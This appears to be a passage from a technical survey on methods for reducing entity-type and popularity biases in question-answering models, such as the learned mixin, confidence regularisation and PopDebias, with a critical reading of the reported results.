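Suppose a passage names a person, a date and a city, and no training question asks about a place. A bias-only model that sees only entity types learns that cities are never the answer, and gives the three candidates probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. At the start of training, the main model gives each candidate a third, so the combined probabilities are also 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. If the person is the right answer, a training step lowers the main model's score for each wrong candidate in proportion to that candidate's combined probability. The city's score therefore drops by 0.05 units, compared with 0.33 in ordinary training. The main model learns little about cities being wrong, because the bias-only model already gives them a low probability.

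The same reasoning applies to the type bonus, the fixed amount that a reader learns to add to the scores of answers of a common type. The bias-only model supplies this bonus during training, so removing that model afterwards also removes the bonus.

Multiplying the probabilities is justified only if the cue and the rest of the question are independent once the answer is known. Clark and colleagues built an artificial dataset that breaks this assumption, in which the task is to choose one of three labels for a pair of sentences. A marker before the second sentence usually gave the label away, and another marker at the end showed whether the first one was reliable. Where it was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model. Used alone on those examples, the main model gave the label suggested by the first marker a probability of only 22.5%, when an unbiased model would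 give it 33%, so training had biased it against that label.

Their second way of combining the models, the *learned mixin*, lets the main model decide for each question *x* how much the bias counts:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\,\log b\big)$$

The number $g(x)$ can't be negative. At 0 the bias-only model has no influence, at 1 the formula is the bias product, and higher values exaggerate the bias-only model's preferences. On the artificial data, the main model learned to set $g(x)$ to about 0 where the marker was unreliable and 1.9 elsewhere. It gave the suggested label a probability of 34.5%, close to the unbiased figure.

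With the learned mixin, the main model can learn the bias itself and set $g(x)$ near zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Clark and colleagues discourage this with a penalty that is high when the bias part of the formula spreads its probability evenly, as it does when $g(x)$ is zero.

### Holding out all questions about people or places

They tested the method on entity types with TriviaQA-CP ("changing priors"). A classifier with about 95% accuracy sorted the TriviaQA questions into those about people (roughly 25%), locations (20%) and everything else. The location version has 60,133 training examples, none of them location questions, and a test set of 1,992 location questions. The person version does the same with people, using 52,953 training examples and 2,865 test questions. Each question comes with one paragraph that contains an answer.

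The bias-only model sees only the labels that a named-entity recogniser gives to the words of the paragraph. Words without a label all receive the average score of the labelled words, so the model can prefer one type of entity to another but can't prefer names in general. The main model is an enlarged BiDAF. The table gives exact-match scores on the held-out type and on ordinary test questions:

| Training method | Locations, held out | Ordinary questions | Persons, held out | Ordinary questions |
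|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.2 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 55.3 |
| Reweighting | 40.1 | 59.2 | 40.0 | 55.4 |
| Bias product | 44.4 | 60.0 | 40.6 | 55.2 |
| Learned mixin | 41.2 | 61.6 | 41.3 | 56.1 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 47.8 | 57.7 | 44.4 | 54.8 |

Reweighting, a simpler method included for comparison, gives less weight to training questions when the bias-only model assigns their correct answers higher probability. It barely changed the scores. The learned mixin with the penalty gained 6.5 points on locations and 4.7 on persons, and lost 1.5 and 0.4 points, respectively, on ordinary questions. The penalty raised the average $g(x)$ on the location version from 0.25, at which the model made little use of the bias-only model, to 5.01.

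Clark and colleagues suggest that the gain on persons is smaller because the main model has trouble telling people from other named entities, such as organisations and groups. It would then never learn a strong expectation against persons, and the method would have less to remove. This explanation loosely fits the scores with ordinary training, which were 18.0 points lower on held-out locations than on ordinary questions and 15.6 points lower on held-out persons. But location and person questions may differ in difficulty, and counting how often the model answered a "who" question with something other than a person would give better evidence.

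The gains are hard to judge for two reasons. The researchers had no separate data with a similar shift in types, so they chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the test scores, which makes the best row of the table somewhat optimistic. They acknowledge this. They also don't report how a reader trained on all types would score on the same held-out questions. Without that score, it is unclear whether the 6.5-point gain recovers most of the lost performance or only a small part of it, since a model that was never trained on location questions also lacks skills that correcting its bias cannot supply.

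The same method raised BiDAF's F1 on Jia and Liang's AddSent test from 42.5 to 51.8. For this test, the bias-only model picked the sentence with the most words in common with the question, leaving out pronouns and numbers because the planted sentences never repeat those from the question. With pronouns and numbers included, F1 rose only to 48.3, so 3.5 points of the gain depended on detailed knowledge of the test. F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9, a larger loss than in the TriviaQA-CP experiment.

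The drawbacks arise because the main model learns little from questions that the bias-only model already answers well, which in effect shrinks the training set. Few questions can be answered from entity labels alone, which may be why the trade-off was smallest on TriviaQA-CP.

### Three methods against the entity count

Accuracy on TriviaQA-CP's shifted test does not directly show whether the model relies less on entity type. Mikula and colleagues measured this reliance with prediction bias, the gap in accuracy between two groups of questions after a deduction for chance. They tried three methods on BERT, each targeting one feature at a time, such as the number of entities of the type asked for.

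- *Resampling* repeats training questions from the smaller group until both groups are equally large.
- The *learned mixin* works as above, with the penalty. The bias-only model is a BERT network that the researchers trained from scratch on only the group of questions that ordinary models do better on.
- *Confidence regularisation* starts from an ordinary reader. A new model learns to reproduce that reader's probabilities, but the researchers first make them less confident on questions that the bias-only model finds easy.

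The table gives the results for the entity count. The "harder half" is the group on which the model does worse, and the last three columns are F1 scores on other datasets, as changes from ordinary training:

| Method | Prediction bias | Exact match, harder half | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.5 | 78.6 | 29.8 (score) | 67.8 (score) | 46.1 (score) |
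| Resampling | 1.6 | 79.4 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Learned mixin | 0.0 | 75.6 | −0.1 | −9.5 | −1.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 2.4 | 79.5 | −1.0 | +5.9 | +2.0 |

The learned mixin removed the measured bias by making the model worse. The harder half lost 3 points, and the easier half must have lost at least 5 for the gap to close as it did. The score on Natural Questions fell by 9.5. The choice of bias-only model may be responsible. The one in the TriviaQA-CP experiment received only entity labels, whereas this one received whole questions and passages and could learn anything that helps with the easier group. Training a model to differ from it can therefore also discourage legitimate reading. Mikula and colleagues tuned the method's settings on another feature, the distance between the answer and the question's words, which can't have helped either.

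Resampling probably changed very little, although it looks like the best of the three methods because every column improves a little. The two groups contain 5,006 and 5,564 validation questions. If the training set splits similarly, balancing the groups means repeating about one question in twenty. The drop in prediction bias from 2.5 to 1.6 is not much larger than the half-point shifts that random sampling in the measure produces by itself. Shinoda and colleagues' experiments also suggest that changing the mixture of questions doesn't close the gap for entity type.

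Confidence regularisation raised scores on Natural Questions by 5.9 points without changing the entity gap. When it targeted word-distance bias, it raised scores on Natural Questions by 7.5 points, but that bias grew by 1.1. Averaged over six features, it raised scores on the other datasets by 2.3 points, while resampling lowered them by 0.5 and the learned mixin lowered them by 5.3. Mikula and colleagues conclude that better transfer to other datasets is not evidence of less bias, and suggest that the datasets share many of the same biases. Scores may also improve because learning from a second model's probabilities, which show how close the alternatives were, helps a model generalise whether or not it removes a bias.

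Targeting one bias can also strengthen another, which an evaluation of only the targeted feature would miss. Using the learned mixin against the entity count raised prediction bias for word distance by 3.8 points. Confidence regularisation aimed at any of the five other features raised the entity gap by 1.6 to 2.2 points, nearly doubling it in most cases.

Resampling, the learned mixin and confidence regularisation all require a program that computes the suspected feature for every training question. The last two also need a bias-only model and more training. Ordinary training and resampling converged within 10,000 steps, while confidence regularisation took 20,000 to 30,000 and the learned mixin took 60,000 to 100,000. The researchers ran each configuration once, so differences of about a point might not appear in a repeat run.

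### Training on questions written to defeat a reader

Annotators can collect harder questions without a description of the bias, because they find a model's weaknesses by trial and error. When Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on AdversarialQA instead of SQuAD, its small entity gap on the SQuAD questions disappeared, and its prediction bias for word distance fell from 4.8 to 1.7. AdversarialQA was the only one of the three alternative training sets to reduce every bias that exceeded the human level.

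Accuracy on the harder half fell by 2 to 6 points for every feature tested. Some of that loss comes from moving to a new dataset, which has its own conventions for where an answer begins and ends. In a 2021 experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, models trained on adversarially collected questions did better on other adversarial questions but worse on ordinary datasets.

Clark and colleagues point out that a model can easily do well on a test like AddSent if it trains on examples of the same kind. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's large ELECTRA model did well after such training. But the method requires knowing the form of the attack in advance, and the benefit can vanish when that form changes, as it did for Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF.

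### Dividing out fame

These methods require changing how a model is trained, which few users of a large language model can do. PopDebias, the correction proposed in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, changes only the probabilities that a model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. It treats each probability as the product of a bias toward famous names and the model's estimate that the option is correct, and tries to divide out the bias.

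In practice, it multiplies the probability $p_i$ of each option by a weight and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$w_i = 1 - s\,r_i \qquad\qquad q_i = \frac{p_i w_i}{\sum_j p_j w_j}$$

Here $r_i$ is the option's popularity divided by that of the most famous option, and *s* is the estimated strength of the bias. To estimate *s*, the researchers take 10% of the questions, with their answers, and fit a small regression that predicts how much more popular the model's pick is than the correct answer. The regression uses the model's confidence, the popularity of its pick and the spread of popularity scores across the four options. A last step moves all the probabilities towards 25%, which lowers the model's confidence but can't change which option comes first.

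The paper works through an example in which *s* is 0.732 and the correct answer is C:

| Option | Popularity | Probability before | Weight | Probability after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40% | 0.268 | 22.1% |
| B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.523 | 27.0% |
| C | 0.35 | 20% | 0.722 | 29.8% |
| D | 0.40 | 15% | 0.682 | 21.1% |

The model's answer changes from A to C, which is correct and is also the least famous option. If A had been correct, the same arithmetic would have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

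The largest reported gain is 54.1 points, for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the MuSiQue questions in the popular trap, where its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 85.2%. In the popular trap, the correct answer is always the least famous option, so a program that never read the question and always chose the least famous name would score 100%. A penalty on fame moves a model towards that program. These are the results for six models on the same questions:

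| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 33% | 31.1% | 85.2% | 54.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 29.9% | 81.5% | 51.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40% | 26.1% | 77.0% | 50.9 |
| Phi-4 | 73% | 52.6% | 74.0% | 21.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78% | 45.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 33.6% | 54.3% | 20.7 |

Before the correction, Falcon-7B was barely better than guessing and answered half as many questions correctly as Phi-4, but after it Falcon-7B scores higher. No correction can add knowledge to a model, so most of Falcon's gain must come from the design of the questions. The gains are closely related to confidence, with less confident models gaining more. Suppose *s* is 0.7, the three distractors have a relative popularity of 1, and the answer has 0.2, about the MuSiQue average. The weights are then 0.30 and 0.86, which multiplies the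 answer's odds against each distractor by 2.9. A model that assigns 33% to its top choice, a distractor, will switch to the correct answer if it assigned that answer more than about 12%. A model that assigns 83% to a distractor will not switch, because only 17% is left for the other three options.

The six versions of PopMCQ allow a better test, since the answer's fame differs between them. The figures are averages over 22 models and four datasets:

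| Version | Fame of the answer, by design | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular trap | Least famous | 43.8% | 75.8% | 31.9 |
| Gradient | Least famous | 42.4% | 64.5% | 22.1 |
| Direct contest | Not fixed | 40.1% | 55.9% | 15.7 |
| None of the above | Counts as zero | 14.5% | 25.9% | 11.4 |
| Baseline (random distractors) | Not fixed | 42.5% | 49.6% | 7.2 |
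| Reverse control | Most famous | 43.3% | 45.8% | 2.5 |

A penalty on fame should lower accuracy in the reverse control. Accuracy instead rose by 2.5 points, which the researchers take as a sign that PopDebias corrects only where fame and truth conflict. But if the correct answer really is the most famous of the four options, PopDebias gives it the smallest weight, so any option that scored higher before the correction still scores higher afterwards. On such a question, PopDebias can make a right answer wrong but cannot make a wrong answer right, so accuracy can only stay the same or fall.

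The gain must come from the questions that kept their random distractors because no obscure ones were available, since the answer to those questions need not be the most famous option. The researchers don't report results for these questions separately, so the harm to the rest is unknown. If, for example, half of the questions had random distractors and gained 7.2 points, as in the baseline, the other half must have lost about 2 points.

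The baseline gain is not conclusive either. In PopMCQ, the typical correct answer is 9% to 17% as popular as the most famous distractor, so penalising fame usually favours the correct answer even when the distractors are random. In an exam about well-known people, the penalty would usually favour wrong answers. A fair test needs questions in which the famous option is right as often as it is wrong, like the balanced subset that Lehmann and colleagues built for comparing entities. Until someone runs such a test, nobody will know how much PopDebias lowers ordinary accuracy.

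PopDebias needs the probabilities of the options, which most commercial models don't provide, and a popularity score for every option. It works only for multiple-choice questions. It adds negligible computation.

### Blurring the name

Replacing names with arbitrary markers, as Hermann and colleagues did, removes everything a model associates with a name, including its fame but also useful information such as whether it belongs to a person or a city. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) proposes a milder change that perturbs each entity with similar, or *neighbouring*, entities. If a passage is about Germany, the neighbours might be Austria and Poland. The change should preserve what these names share, such as being European countries, but weaken associations particular to Germany, such as whom it fought and when. The model then has to take such facts from the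 passage.

The method intervenes during training for models whose parameters are accessible, and in the prompt for models that can be reached only that way. The paper calls both versions causal interventions because they change only the entity in the text, which breaks the link between a particular name and a particular answer. In experiments on reading comprehension and relation extraction (identifying how two things in a text are related), both versions improved performance and reduced conflicts between the model's stored knowledge and the text.

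The method requires a program that finds the entities and a way to choose their neighbours, but the user doesn't need to know which names a model is biased about. It suits the problem that Longpre and colleagues studied, where a model answers from memory even when the passage contradicts it. It should do less against the other biases, because a neighbour of the same type leaves the answer-type cue intact and occurs as many times as the original name did. The method also discards knowledge that may be correct and necessary, such as the fact that Berbatov is Bulgarian. Tighidet and colleagues found that replacing every entity in a passage with an invented one lowered accuracy by about 1 to 5 points in five models. This gives only a rough idea of the possible loss of accuracy, because the new names were not neighbours of the old ones.

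### Asking the model to reason first

Using step-by-step reasoning requires no knowledge of the bias. When Lehmann and colleagues asked three Qwen3 models to compare rivers, mountains and other entities, step-by-step reasoning raised the models' accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

The models' answers also agreed more often with the numbers they gave when asked directly, again by 5 to 9 points, though still not always. A model that first recalled both numbers and then compared them would be consistent almost every time, but some replies reasoned from rules of thumb, some skipped the reasoning, and others reached the 1,024-token limit before answering. The method did not lower accuracy, but it used up to a thousand tokens on a question that otherwise needs a one-word reply.

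*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports that a step-by-step prompt hardly helps in the popular trap, with changes from −4.3 to +3.8 points across four models. The prompt asked the model to think through each option, but the researchers seem to have read the answer from the probabilities of the very next token, which would have left the model no room to write any steps. A warning that popular options may be wrong did no better, with changes from −4.2 to +2.8 points. Ten worked examples raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 2 points but also slightly increased how often it picked one of the two most famous options.

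Reasoning works best when the model knows the relevant facts and only has to use them, as when it compares the lengths of two rivers. It helps less when the prompt contains misleading text. Lee and colleagues' hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue by 50 points, even though the model reasons before answering.
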